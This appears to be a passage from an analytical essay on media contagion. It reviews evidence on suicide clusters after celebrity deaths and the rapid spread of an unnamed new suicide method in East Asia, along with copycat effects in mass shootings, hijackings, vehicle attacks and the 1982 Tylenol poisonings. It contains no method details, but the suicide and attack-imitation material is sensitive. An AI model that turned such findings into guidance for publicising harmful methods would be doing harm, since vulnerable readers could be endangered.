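Hawley and colleagues describe two forms of identification with the person who died. It is vertical when a reader admires somebody of higher standing, and horizontal when the reader sees a person like themselves, for instance of the same age or sex. The larger rises in suicides after entertainers' deaths fit vertical identification. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' review of fiction includes another observation that fits it, that suicides do not increase when the famous person is widely seen as a villain.

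The Williams case is weaker evidence for horizontal identification than it first appears. Fink and colleagues suggest that the excess was greatest among people who resembled him. Men accounted for 1,398 of the extra deaths, but men die by suicide much more often than women, and deaths exceeded the forecast by about 11% among men and 10% among women. The age group with the largest excess was 30 to 44, and Williams was 63.

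If repeated coverage makes suicide seem normal, that could explain why Phillips found larger rises when a story stayed on the front page longer, and why the heavy coverage in New York had an effect even though no celebrity was involved. This mechanism is hard to test separately, because newspapers usually repeat the stories readers care about most.

Information about the method is the remaining mechanism, and the main evidence for it is the rate ratio of 1.30 for suicides by the same method. This information could increase deaths even if it led no additional people to attempt suicide. Gunnell and Biddle explain that many attempts are one-off events and that survivors can receive treatment, so a shift to a more lethal method would increase deaths.

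An attack idea that nobody has used, such as Method A, could at first work only through this last mechanism, so we can't assume that the 13% or 30% rises after celebrity suicides also apply to a bare idea. Both figures include the effect of fame, and somebody may copy a method because they admire the person who used it, not because the method was new to them.

The meta-analysis covered methods that were already in common use, so in most of these studies a report mainly reminded readers of a method they already knew. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded 19 papers on emerging methods, partly because so few people had used those methods before the coverage began. Those are the cases in which a report could have told readers about a method they didn't know.

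Recent research has not overturned the general finding. The weak correlations that Marzano and colleagues reported in 2025 come from a single location. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on media and violence whose literature search ran to September 2026, still calls suicide "the best-established imitation effect".

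## What happens when the reported suicide method is new

In November 1998, Hong Kong newspapers reported in detail on a woman's suicide by a method almost unknown there. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014), who compared death records across East and Southeast Asia, counted only four deaths by this method in Hong Kong from 1995 to 1997, then 21 in 1998 and 149 in 1999. By 2003 it was the territory's second most common method and accounted for a quarter of all suicides, according to Wu, Chen and Yip (2012), in *Suicide Methods in Asia*. The newspaper reports introduced many readers to a method they had never considered, unlike the coverage behind the 30% rise in same-method deaths after celebrity suicides, so this episode is the most direct evidence on the effect of novelty.

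### How the new method spread

The mix of suicide methods in a country usually changes very slowly. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* cites an international comparison in which the new method was the exception. In Taiwan, deaths by this method rose from 32 in 1998 to 1,576 in 2006, when they made up 31% of all suicides. In Japan, they more than doubled in a year, from 1,556 in 2002 to 3,662 in 2003. South Korea recorded 115 deaths in 2007 and 1,290 in 2011. Singapore never had more than 23 in a year, and Chang and colleagues saw no marked rise in Malaysia, the Philippines or Thailand, where the records are less complete.

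The five places with a rise had an estimated 49,738 more deaths by the new method up to 2011 than if each had stayed at its earlier level. About two-thirds of these were in Japan, where the estimate is least reliable because the official category also covers similar methods. That category already contained more than a thousand deaths a year before the rise, and a different method within it spread in 2008. The total also includes people who would otherwise have died by another method, so it doesn't measure how many additional people died.

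The order in which places were affected suggests that people learned of the method by reading about it. Hong Kong and Taiwan use the same written characters, so people in Taiwan could follow the Hong Kong reports. Japan and South Korea use other languages, and the method spread there years later. Chang and colleagues also mention differences in cultural attitudes and in access to the means. But they found no sign that access had rapidly increased during the decade, so a change in access cannot explain why deaths rose when they did.

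The method later reached mainland China, where Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2015) searched 335 newspapers and found reports of 109 people who had attempted suicide using it. The earliest report was from 2002. The next two were about a man from Hong Kong and a man from Taiwan, and more than half of the cases were in the province that borders Hong Kong. Newspaper reports are a poor substitute for death records, since a change in what editors print would look like a change in deaths.

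A smaller episode in northern Sri Lanka began similarly, with wide local coverage of the suicides of two schoolgirls. One hospital's cases involving the same method then rose from none in 1980 to 23 in 1981, 46 in 1982 and 103 in 1983, according to *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011). These counts have no comparison group, and people could have heard about the method from neighbours as well as from the press.

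### What the newspapers contributed

In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues found 16% more deaths by the new method the day after each news item about it (confidence interval 7% to 26%). They used two of the three main newspapers, which carried 334 items on the new method and 5,253 on all other methods. They also found an association six and seven days after items on the new method. For other methods, they found no association on any of the seven days they checked. None of the stories about the new method appeared on a front page, and its early spread did not involve a celebrity, so prominence and fame are unlikely explanations.

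Editors also seem to have found the new method more newsworthy, since coverage rose much more after a death by it than after a death by another method. This coverage peaked in February 2002, and deaths peaked in June and stayed high although coverage had fallen. Chen and colleagues think that by then almost everybody had heard of the method, from the press or from other people, so few could still learn of it from another story. If they are right, u, the share of people who lacked the idea in the formula for added harm, had fallen close to zero. The 16% would then understate the harm done by the earliest reports, because it counts only the next day's deaths, and an early report also adds to the number of people who know of the method from then on. Press rules about a new method would therefore matter most in the first months.

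*Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) found a different pattern in Hong Kong, where the number of additional deaths after a newspaper article differed little between the new method and other methods. The study used data on 6,958 suicides between September 1998 and December 2005 and 6,308 newspaper articles about suicides. Its model estimates how many more deaths and articles follow each death or article, allowing for divorce, unemployment and property prices. On average, one article about the new method was followed by 0.562 additional deaths by that method, mostly within a day or two, and one article about another method was followed by 0.504 additional deaths by other methods.

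The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the Taiwan study measured percentage increases in deaths and the Hong Kong study measured numbers of additional deaths. In Hong Kong, other methods accounted for about four times as many deaths as the new method, so a similar number of additional deaths per article is a much larger percentage increase for the new method.

The percentages for Taiwan can likewise be converted into deaths. Chang and colleagues' figures imply an average of 0.67 deaths a day by the new method over the study period, so a 16% rise is about 0.11 extra deaths a day. Other methods averaged about 8.4 deaths a day, so the same number of extra deaths would raise that figure by only 1.3%. Chen and colleagues estimated a rise of zero for other methods, give or take about one percentage point. Some difference between new and familiar methods remains, but it is much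 smaller than a comparison of 16% with zero suggests. The number of deaths is also the better measure of harm, and on that measure the Hong Kong study is evidence against a special effect of novelty.

The study's results for separate periods also suggest that novelty was not the main cause. If it were, articles about the new method should have had the largest effect in the early years. The estimate was 0.62 deaths per article from 1998 to 2001, 0.66 from 2002 to 2004 and 0.51 in 2005, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. For articles about other methods, the estimate rose from 0.49 in the first period to 0.74 in the last. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the style of reporting may explain why articles about familiar methods also had an effect. Hong Kong newspapers often printed photographs and details of the person, the place and the method, whether or not the method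 was new.

The new method did differ in one respect. Each death by it was followed by another 0.122 deaths by the same method, separately from the effect of any article, perhaps because people heard about it from one another. One article therefore leads to 0.562 deaths directly, those deaths lead to 0.562 × 0.122 = 0.069 more, and so on. The whole chain adds up to:

**0.562 / (1 − 0.122) = 0.64 deaths per article**

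The later steps add about 14% to the direct effect. The chain then dies out because each death leads to only 0.122 others on average, so this kind of imitation could not have sustained the method's spread without new articles or other causes of suicide. For other methods, the figure was 0.044 per death, which is too low to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two figures could also be chance, so it is uncertain whether new methods are imitated more than familiar ones.

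The sum also doesn't show that an article causes 0.64 deaths, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. The sample contained about 1,460 articles on the new method. At 0.562 deaths each, they would account for about 820 of the roughly 1,380 deaths by that method, or 59%. The same calculation for other methods gives 44%. Newspapers would then be responsible for almost half of all suicides in Hong Kong over seven years, whereas the American contagion model described earlier assumed that contagion of every kind causes 10% of suicides in ordinary times.

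In the model, deaths also had no detectable effect on later coverage, which is odd because every article in the sample reported a death. About a fifth of the deaths had only an approximate date, which makes the order of events harder to establish. A factor missing from the model may also have raised both deaths and coverage. That would inflate the estimates for both new and familiar methods, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the size of either effect.

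### The Taiwanese case of 1994

Taiwanese newspapers had reported the new method four years before the Hong Kong case. In July 1994, two teenage girls from the same school in Taipei died together by this method, and the press covered their deaths extensively for about a week. The method did not spread, and Chang and colleagues count 13 deaths by it in Taiwan in 1995 and 12 in 1996.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, both about how the press framed the story. Reports suggested that the girls were in a relationship that Taiwanese society disapproved of, and readers may be less inclined to imitate someone they regard as an outsider. The coverage also focused on the loss of two gifted students. The headlines Chen and colleagues quote mention the girls' school or their farewell notes, but not the method. The Hong Kong press, by contrast, described the method in detail and favourably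 in 1998.

Both explanations are guesses made afterwards, and a single case cannot show which is right. The amount of coverage also differed, since the 1994 reports lasted a week and the later ones continued for years. But the case shows that a report of a new method can reach a large audience without starting a wave of deaths. In the formula, a (the chance that someone adopts an idea that is new to them) can be close to zero even when u is close to one.

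The method also remained novel after it was widely publicized. Many people in Taiwan must have read about it in 1994, but few seem to have seen it as an option until the reports from Hong Kong arrived.

### Cognitive availability

Most prevention research has studied physical availability, meaning whether a person can obtain the means, rather than cognitive availability. The spread of the new method is hard to explain by physical availability, because the means had been available for years before people began to use them for suicide.

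A report can raise a method's cognitive availability by telling readers about a new method or reminding them of a familiar one. Readers can learn of a method only once but can be reminded of it many times. If informing readers were all that mattered, reports of familiar methods would have little effect. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Taiwan, but the Hong Kong results suggest that reminders, or identification with the person who died, also matter.

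Interviews provide some evidence that the information reached people at risk. Chen and colleagues cite a study in Taiwan in which 87% of people who survived an attempt by the new method said that media reports contributed to their choice. Chang and colleagues cite another, from England, in which more than a third of the people who died by the method had found information about it online.

The 87% figure concerns the choice of method, not the decision to attempt suicide. Someone who had already decided to attempt suicide could truthfully say that the press had influenced their choice of method. The answers also came from survivors, who may differ from those who died, and depended on their memories of a crisis. The interviews are good evidence that reports change which method people use, but they cannot show whether more people died as a result.

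Data on internet searches are less helpful. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* (Paul, Mergl and Hegerl, 2017) compared German searches with deaths by a newly emerging type of method from 2007 to 2015. Searches for one related term rose and fell with these deaths, but so did searches for "depression", often more closely. With only nine yearly figures, any two quantities that are both rising will look strongly related.

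### Did total suicides rise?

Hong Kong's figures suggest that the new method added deaths rather than only replacing deaths by other methods. The totals below are calculated from Chang and colleagues' counts and percentages and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Year | New method | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 21 | 930 | 950 |
| 2001 | 257 | 800 | 1,060 |
| 2003 | 325 | 940 | 1,270 |
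| 2011 | 101 | 650 | 750 |

Between 1998 and 2001, deaths by the new method rose by 236 and deaths by other methods fell by about 130, so people switching methods could account for about half of the new method's early rise. By 2003, deaths by other methods had returned to their earlier level, and total suicides had risen by about the number of deaths the new method had added. Thomas and colleagues report that the suicide rate rose from 12 per 100,000 people before the first reported case to 18.6 in 2003.

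Hong Kong's property prices also fell sharply after the 1997 financial crisis and did not recover until after 2003. Cheng and colleagues found that suicides by every method were more common when prices were low. Without the new method, the downturn might have pushed deaths by other methods well above their 1998 level, so some of the people who used the new method in 2003 might have died anyway. After 2003, deaths by new and familiar methods fell together, which also suggests that they shared some causes.

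In Cheng and colleagues' model, articles about the new method had almost no effect on deaths by other methods in the following days. If the articles had mainly led people to switch methods, those deaths should have fallen. The model could have missed a slower change, in which someone who would have used another method in June used the new one in March instead.

Thomas and colleagues tested this more broadly, using three methods that spread at different times in two places. The table shows, for each sex, the change in suicides per 100,000 people aged 15 and over.

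| Place and period | Sex | Emerging method | Other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | Men | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
| | Women | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | Men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| | Women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | Men | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |
| | Women | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 |

The total rose in five of the six groups. The exception was women in England and Wales after 1975. Among them, the emerging method remained rare and deaths by other methods fell by about half. Among men there, a fall in deaths by other methods offset about an eighth of the rise in deaths by the emerging method in the first period and a quarter in the second. The comparison for the first period is less reliable because the First World War had disturbed suicide rates just before that period began.

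Taiwan had the largest rise, but it is harder to interpret. Total suicides had been rising since about 1992, and the trend did not change when the new method appeared in 1999. Deaths by other methods rose rapidly until 1997 and then more slowly. The new method may have added deaths when the total would otherwise have levelled off, or it may have been used by people who would otherwise have died by other methods. Thomas and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely, because the rise in deaths by other methods slowed two years before the new one appeared, but they cannot rule it out.

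Differences within Taiwan support the view that the new method added suicides rather than only replacing other methods. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues (2010) found that suicide had been more common in rural areas than in cities, and that this gap shrank greatly when the new method spread, mainly in the cities. Switching methods alone would not have narrowed the gap. Something else might have raised urban suicides, but it would have had to affect the cities at the same time as the new method.

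Results elsewhere are mixed. In Japan, deaths by other methods fell among men as the new method spread, which suggests substitution, but total suicides rose among women. In South Korea and Singapore, Chang and colleagues found no associated rise in total suicides. The new method accounted for only 7% of suicides in South Korea and 5% in Singapore in 2011, so any effect on the total would have been hard to detect. In Germany, Paul and colleagues found that yearly deaths by the emerging type of method rose by 278 among men and 75 among women between 2007 and 2015. The overall suicide rate rose significantly only among women, and several other methods also became more common, so the emerging method explains at most part of that rise.

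The case that looks most like substitution comes from New York City. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides there before and after the publication of a book that recommended certain methods to people with terminal illnesses. Deaths by one of these methods increased substantially in the following year, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. A study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* found that deaths by the same method across the United States were 31% higher in the year of publication than in the year before. Deaths by a second method in the book rose by 5%.

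A city's total number of suicides varies too much to show whether these people would have died anyway. Suppose a city normally has about 600 suicides a year and a book leads 20 people to use a rare method. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 24, so 20 additional deaths would not stand out. If all 20 had switched from other methods, the drop in deaths by those methods would be just as hard to see. The New York result is therefore consistent with complete substitution, no substitution or anything in between. Because the book also gave instructions, the result cannot separate the effect of a new idea from that of technical detail.

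No study has directly measured what share of a new method's users would otherwise have lived. Thomas and colleagues assumed 30%, because suicides in England and Wales had fallen by about that much when one common method became unavailable. On that assumption, about 205 of the 683 deaths a year by the new method in Taiwan between 1999 and 2006 were additional. In the formula, s, the share who would have done equal harm anyway, is then 0.7, close to the 0.6 invented for Method A. Hong Kong's totals would allow a lower s, and therefore more added deaths, but only if the economic crisis contributed little to the rise.

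## Imitation in mass shootings, hijackings and vehicle attacks

Mass killings are much rarer than suicides. *USA Today* counted 232 in the United States between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four victims killed. Nearly seven times that number of people died by the new suicide method in Taiwan in 2006 alone. With so few mass killings, researchers learn little by comparing the weeks before and after a single news story, so they test whether attacks across the whole series follow one another more closely than they would by chance.

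### Contagion or chance

Random events cluster more than most people expect. A total of 232 killings in eight years is an average of one every 12.6 days. If they happened independently and at a constant rate, another killing would follow about two-thirds of them within two weeks. So an attack soon after a famous one is weak evidence of imitation.

Many researchers use a self-exciting model, in which each attack briefly raises the chance of another:

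**expected attacks today = baseline + k × (the sum, over all earlier attacks, of the share of each one's effect that falls today)**

The baseline is the rate without contagion, and k is the average number of further attacks that each attack directly sets off. The effect is strongest right after an attack and then fades. If it lasts 13 days on average, 63% of the further attacks come within 13 days and 90% within 30. Researchers fit the model to the dates of real attacks, then check whether it fits clearly better than a model with k set to zero. Anything else that raises the rate for a few weeks can look like contagion, so the result depends on how well the baseline accounts for such changes.

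*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano et al., 2015) was the first paper to apply this model to mass murder. It used the *USA Today* list and a separate list of 188 school shootings, with a running average as the baseline. For mass killings with firearms, k was 0.30 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), and for school shootings it was 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42). The effect lasted about 13 days in both cases, though the data for mass killings were consistent with anything from 4 to 47 days. Further attacks can also set off others, so a k of 0.30 gives 0.30 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43 additional mass killings in the whole chain.

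Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion after shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But their estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, and its interval ran from zero to 0.62, so the data were too imprecise to show whether the two kinds of shooting differ. They also found that attacks close together in time were no closer together on the map than other attacks. This is consistent with national news spreading the effect, but also with there being no effect, and the study did not measure news coverage.

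### Studies that found no contagion

Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, compared the real clusters of killings with those in 500 simulations, each with 232 random dates. They found no evidence of short-term contagion but thought longer-term copycat effects might exist. *Random Acts of Violence?* extended the period to October 2016 and found that 323 mass killings were spread evenly over time. Within each category, such as family killings or public killings, the time since the last attack did not appear to help predict when the next would come.

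*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, a reply to Lankford and Tomek, reanalysed the same 232 killings and found more of them in the first few days after an earlier one than a random model predicts. The contagion model scored 260.8 and the random model 272.3 on a measure that rewards good fit and penalises complexity. Lower is better, and the difference is clear. The two models predicted similar numbers of killings within 14 days of an earlier one, so a test that groups events into two-week periods could easily miss a cluster in the first few days. The better score favours contagion over a constant random rate, but not over every other explanation for clustering.

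Lankford and Tomek had also compared killings that received different levels of public attention, but such a comparison cannot show what the news coverage itself caused. Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, tried to isolate the effect of coverage on *ABC World News Tonight*, a national evening programme, from January 2013 to June 2016. A wave of violence might increase both coverage and later shootings, so they looked for something that changed the coverage but had no other connection with American shootings. They chose deaths around the world from extreme temperatures and wildfires. When more people died in these disasters, the programme spent less time on shootings. Economists call this kind of factor an instrumental variable, and it changes the amount of coverage somewhat as a lottery would.

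An ordinary regression showed no relationship between coverage and later shootings. With the instrument, each additional percentage point of airtime devoted to shootings led to 0.83 more shootings in the following week. Shootings took up 3.7% of airtime on average, so coverage would account for about three shootings a week, or 55% of the total. The effect disappeared after about 12 days. Jetter and Walker also tested whether coverage predicted shootings in the week before it, which would have suggested an error, and found that it did not.

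The study is better evidence that coverage has some effect than of how large the effect is. The estimate of 55% is hard to believe, because the study counted any shooting in which at least four people were hit, whether or not anyone died, and the programme ran a headline about a shooting on only 468 of 1,205 days. In another version of the analysis, coverage explained 96% of deaths in mass shootings, which would leave almost nothing for any other cause. The instrument also depended partly on the four days with the most disaster deaths. When Jetter and Walker left them out, it fell below the usual minimum for statistical strength, although the result remained significant.

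*When severe violence becomes a script* describes research by Fox and colleagues that reached a different conclusion. They found that shootings increased coverage, but coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. They studied only public mass shootings, a much smaller group than the 912 shootings in Jetter and Walker's data, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect.

### The most recent evidence

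Two recent studies focus on public attacks, which receive far more coverage than family killings or killings connected with other crimes. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect, according to *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026).

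Diouane and Silver analysed 200 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2024 to test whether an attacker's survival or death influences the fate of later attackers. They used a self-exciting model with two types of event: shootings the attacker survived and shootings in which the attacker died at the scene. Each shooting of the first type set off an estimated 0.34 of the second (interval 0.09 to 0.81), over about 20 days. The effects in the other directions were smaller. Averaged over all 200 shootings, the estimates imply about 0.24 further shootings per attack, close to the 0.30 that Towers and colleagues found for a different set of killings.

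This agreement is weaker support for contagion than it looks. The model allowed only values between zero and one for each effect, so it would produce an estimate of some contagion even from random data. It also assumed a constant baseline for 58 years, so a general rise in shootings could look like contagion. When Diouane and Silver used only shootings after 2000, the largest effect fell from 0.34 to 0.23 and its duration fell from 20 days to about four.

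*When severe violence becomes a script* argues that the conflicting studies do not directly contradict one another, because they ask different questions. Many of them do ask different questions. Some count all mass killings, some count only public ones, and Jetter and Walker include shootings in which nobody died. But Towers and colleagues used the same killings over the same years as Lankford and Tomek, so their disagreement is about statistical method. A small short-term effect is plausible, but no study has firmly established it.

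The time window may explain more of the conflict than the choice of model. Diouane and Silver cite research on attackers who took an earlier attacker as a role model. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A test for clusters within two weeks would miss nearly all of these cases. Diouane and Silver also point out that attackers often need a long time to prepare. Someone who attacks within 13 days of a news report had probably been preparing already, and the report may only have hastened the attack. Durkheim raised the same objection about suicide, and these studies do not rule it out.

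### A method or a role

Coverage of an attack can offer an imitator a method of doing harm. It can also offer a role, meaning a kind of person to become and the promise of fame. The two are easy to confuse because most stories contain both.

In mass shootings, imitators mainly copy a role. Americans have known about such attacks for decades, so hardly anyone who intends harm learns from the news that one is possible. In the formula for added harm, u (the share of people who lacked the idea) is therefore close to zero. If coverage still leads to more shootings, it must do so mainly by making the act more attractive or bringing it back to mind.

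Evidence about individual attackers also suggests that fame matters. Jetter and Walker cite records of attackers who modelled themselves on the students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, a pattern known as the Columbine effect. One attacker wrote in 2007 that he was going to be famous, and another observed in 2015 that killing more people seemed to bring more attention. The research on role models found striking similarities in background and behaviour between attackers and the people they copied. An eight-year gap between an attack and its imitation is also easier to explain by a lasting attachment to a person than by the discovery of a method. Such cases are one reason some guidelines ask journalists not to name attackers. They show that fame motivated some attackers, but not how many would have refrained from attacking without the prospect of it.

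Coverage may still teach technique. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) distinguishes coverage that incites others from coverage that lets attackers learn from earlier ones. *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) found that these shootings became substantially deadlier over time. Learning from earlier attackers or competing with them for fame could contribute to such an increase, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

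Like the studies of celebrity suicides, this research measures the effect of heavy publicity for a familiar act, so it helps little in estimating the harm of a bare idea such as Method A. Cases where the form of attack was new are more relevant.

### Aircraft hijackings

Hijackings rose suddenly at the end of the 1960s. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 28 worldwide in 1968, 84 in 1969 and 77 in 1970. Hijacking was already several decades old, but people were finding new uses for it. Many early hijackers wanted to reach Cuba. In November 1971, a man extorted $200,000 from an American airline, escaped and was never found. A series of hijackings for money followed, and in the United States these peaked in 1972.

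Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 treated hijackings for transport and for extortion separately. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports his main results, and the table lists them alongside the estimates from Towers and colleagues. For the shootings, an average duration of 13 days corresponds to a median of nine.

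| Type of act | Further attempts or attacks set off by each | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| School shooting | 0.22 | 9 days |
| Mass killing with firearms | 0.30 | 9 days |
| Successful hijacking for transport | 0.75 | 60 days |
| Successful hijacking for extortion | 2 | 44 days |

Holden attributed 53% of transport hijacking attempts and 85% of extortion attempts to contagion. Successful attempts led only to more attempts of the same type, and failed attempts had no detectable effect.

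These figures suggest that each successful extortion led, directly or through later imitators, to about 13 further attempts, compared with 0.43 further killings for each mass killing. If each success led to two attempts, and such attempts made up 85% of the total, then about 43% of all attempts must have succeeded. Each success would therefore lead to about 0.85 more successes, which gives a total of 2 / (1 − 0.85) further attempts. This total is very sensitive to rounding, but the newest form of hijacking at the time appears to have been the most contagious.

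Hijackers also seem to have copied a successful method more than a role. If fame had been the main attraction, a dramatic failure should have inspired imitators too, at least when the press covered it. Dugan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger, worldwide dataset of attempts. New attempts became more likely after several successful hijackings close together, but not after several failures. Nearly every mass shooter, by contrast, dies or goes to prison, yet some people still take them as models.

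Weak airport security could also have made successes and attempts rise together, even without imitation, because it would make hijackings more likely to succeed and would attract more attempts. But it does not easily explain why transport hijackings led only to more transport hijackings and extortion hijackings only to more extortion hijackings. Contagion probably contributed to the wave, though perhaps less than Holden's percentages suggest.

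People still knew about hijacking, but the wave ended when hijackings became less likely to succeed and more dangerous for the hijackers. According to Jenkins and Butterworth, no hijackers died in 1968 or 1969, but 21 of 120 died in 1972. American airports began to screen every passenger in January 1973. There were 11 hijackings between 1973 and 1976, and Dugan and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Landes that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the new measures.

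### Vehicle attacks

Drivers have deliberately hit members of the public since at least 1964, but such attacks stayed rare for decades. Jenkins and Butterworth (2019), in *Smashing Into Crowds*, found 184 worldwide up to September 2019, 70% of them since the start of 2014. They acknowledge that older attacks with few casualties may be missing, so part of the increase may come from better records. The total had reached 324 by mid-2025.

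Terrorist propaganda explains little of the early increase in vehicle attacks. In 2010, an al-Qaeda magazine urged its readers to carry out such attacks and gave practical advice. Jenkins and Butterworth found no discernible response, and the first attack they could clearly link to jihadism came 55 months later. In July 2016, a vehicle attack in Nice killed 86 people, and 15 more jihadist vehicle attacks followed by September 2019. Another magazine article called for vehicle attacks in November 2016, but its author may also have been imitating earlier attacks.

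The method also spread far beyond jihadists, who carried out only 10% of the 184 attacks. People whom press reports described as mentally unstable carried out 49%, and others had unrelated political motives. In *‘I did my bit’*, Miller and Hayward (2019) argue that so many different people suddenly adopted a weapon that had been available for decades because media coverage and online networks spread the act from one attacker to the next. Jenkins and Butterworth largely agree, but give more weight than Miller and Hayward to security measures that made other kinds of attack harder.

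Jenkins and Butterworth also cite clusters as evidence of contagion. In 2018, for example, 26 of the 35 attacks fell into five clusters, most of which had five attacks in 17 to 24 days. But they did not compare these clusters with what chance would produce. If 35 attacks were spread randomly over a year, about one in eight would be followed by at least four more within 20 days, so several such runs would be normal. The spread of one method among people with unrelated motives is stronger evidence of contagion than the clusters are.

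The failure of the 2010 article is the closest real parallel to a bare idea such as Method A. The article gave an idea and some technical detail to an audience with an unusually high share of people who might act on it, but almost nobody did until others had shown what such an attack could do. In the Taiwanese suicide case of 1994, wide publicity for a little-known method also led to almost no imitation. The chance that someone adopts a new idea (a in the formula) may be very low when nobody has visibly succeeded with it.

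The article may still have had a delayed effect. Israeli officials who traced attackers' internet activity found signs that many had thought of a vehicle attack well before they carried it out. The idea also wasn't completely new in 2010, so the case is not evidence of how people would respond to a method they had never heard of.

Vehicle attacks have not multiplied as hijackings did. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that one reason is the danger to the attacker. About 27% of vehicle attackers died, compared with roughly 5% of hijackers between 1968 and 1972, and a driver cannot hope for asylum or a ransom. This explanation works best for people who weigh risks and rewards, and many of these attackers may not have done so.

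### Triggers and steering

The criminologist Ray Surette distinguishes between media reports that cause someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed and reports that only shape a crime, by giving someone who was already going to offend a method, a target or a style. Surette favours the view that media shape crimes rather than trigger them. "The ship of crime is sailing along," he told A&E, an American television network, and the media can turn it one way or another.

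*Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (Surette, 2022) defines a copycat crime as one whose occurrence or form depends on media content about an earlier crime, which covers both kinds of influence. About a quarter of the adult offenders in Surette's surveys said they had attempted such a crime. That figure does not show how many crimes the media caused, since someone who copied a technique might have offended without it. In an article for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015), Surette also set out seven indicators for judging individual cases. An offender whose case scores high is more likely to have copied an earlier crime, but the score does not show what the offender would have done otherwise.

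Steering can increase the damage even though it does not increase the number of crimes. Suppose 100 people are each about to commit an attack that kills one person. If coverage triggers ten more such attacks, deaths rise from 100 to 110. If it triggers none but steers ten of the original attackers to a method that kills three people each, deaths rise to 120. Steering towards a less deadly method would reduce deaths. In the formula, steering adds no harm only if s, the share who would have done equal harm anyway, is 1.

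Surette also concludes that copying is more common in crimes committed for gain, where the media can supply usable instructions, than in violence that expresses anger or despair, for which most people lack the motive rather than the method. This fits the gap between the estimates for extortion hijackings and mass shootings, and suggests that a new idea is most dangerous when it offers a practical way to get something many people already want.

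The hijacking wave could have involved both triggering and steering. Someone who wanted to reach Cuba might have had no other crime in mind, while an extortionist might have robbed a bank instead. Landes's estimate of the fall in hijackings after 1973 counts only hijackings, so it would not show a switch to other crimes. The studies of vehicle attacks also do not measure what the attackers would otherwise have done, so neither body of research can be used to estimate s.

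## Product tampering after the 1982 Tylenol murders

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking poisoned capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller. Prosecutors have never charged anyone with the murders. The crime took very little skill, so in the formula for added harm, the idea was the scarce part. If that is right, news of the murders gave potential imitators what they lacked, and imitations should have followed quickly.

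Product tampering predated the Tylenol murders, though the idea was new to most Americans. *Product Tampering*, a collection of encyclopedia entries, dates the first cases to the 1890s but reports that few people had heard of the crime before 1982. In 1978, a political group claimed responsibility for contaminating fruit sold in several European countries, and about a dozen people fell ill.

### Reports and confirmed cases

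In the month after the Chicago deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 270 reports of suspected tampering nationwide, according to Time's *Copycats Are on the Prowl*, published that November. The agency had so far judged only 36 of them to be "hardcore, true tamperings". The reports had spread from medicines to sweets, drinks and other food, and more than 40 communities banned trick-or-treating at Halloween. A 2009 Time retrospective said there had been 270 tampering incidents and omitted the FDA's figure of 36, making tampering appear more than seven times as common as the agency had confirmed.

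The Los Angeles Times' *Pepsi Case Was Quick to Tamper With Public Mind* (1993) gives the FDA's figures for three later years.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month after the Chicago deaths | 270 | 36 | 13% |
| 1983 | 874 | 137 | 16% |
| 1986 | 1,714 | 166 | 10% |
| 1992 | 230 | 48 | 21% |

The 36 confirmed cases in one month are the best sign that people imitated the crime itself. In 1983 the average was about 11 a month, so confirmed tampering was roughly three times as common just after the murders. But these counts begin after the murders, and nobody knows how many cases a normal month had before then. There is also no control group, such as a similar country where the press did not cover the story.

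Part of the increase may have come from people checking more carefully. After the murders, millions of people inspected their medicine and food, and some probably found damage or contamination they would have missed before. This affects the number of confirmed cases as well as false alarms, because the FDA could only confirm a case that somebody had noticed. Between 1983 and 1986, reports nearly doubled while confirmed cases rose by only 21%, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of crimes.

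Tampering reports also followed publicity closely from month to month. According to *Product Tampering*, they rose from 20 to 200 a month after a story in early 1984 about contaminated biscuits, then fell to about 10 once coverage ended. They reached 326 in February 1986, when another person died from poisoned Tylenol, and 456 the next month, after reports of glass in baby food. If these figures come from the same count as the annual total, those two months accounted for 46% of all reports in 1986.

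The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz compared the number of complaints with the number of news stories and concluded that each widely publicised case "causes dozens of new crimes" (quoted in Crime Library). The correlation supports a weaker claim, because most complaints were not confirmed and those that came from honest mistakes were not crimes. Many of the crimes were probably lies about tampering.

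### Hoaxes, threats and mistakes

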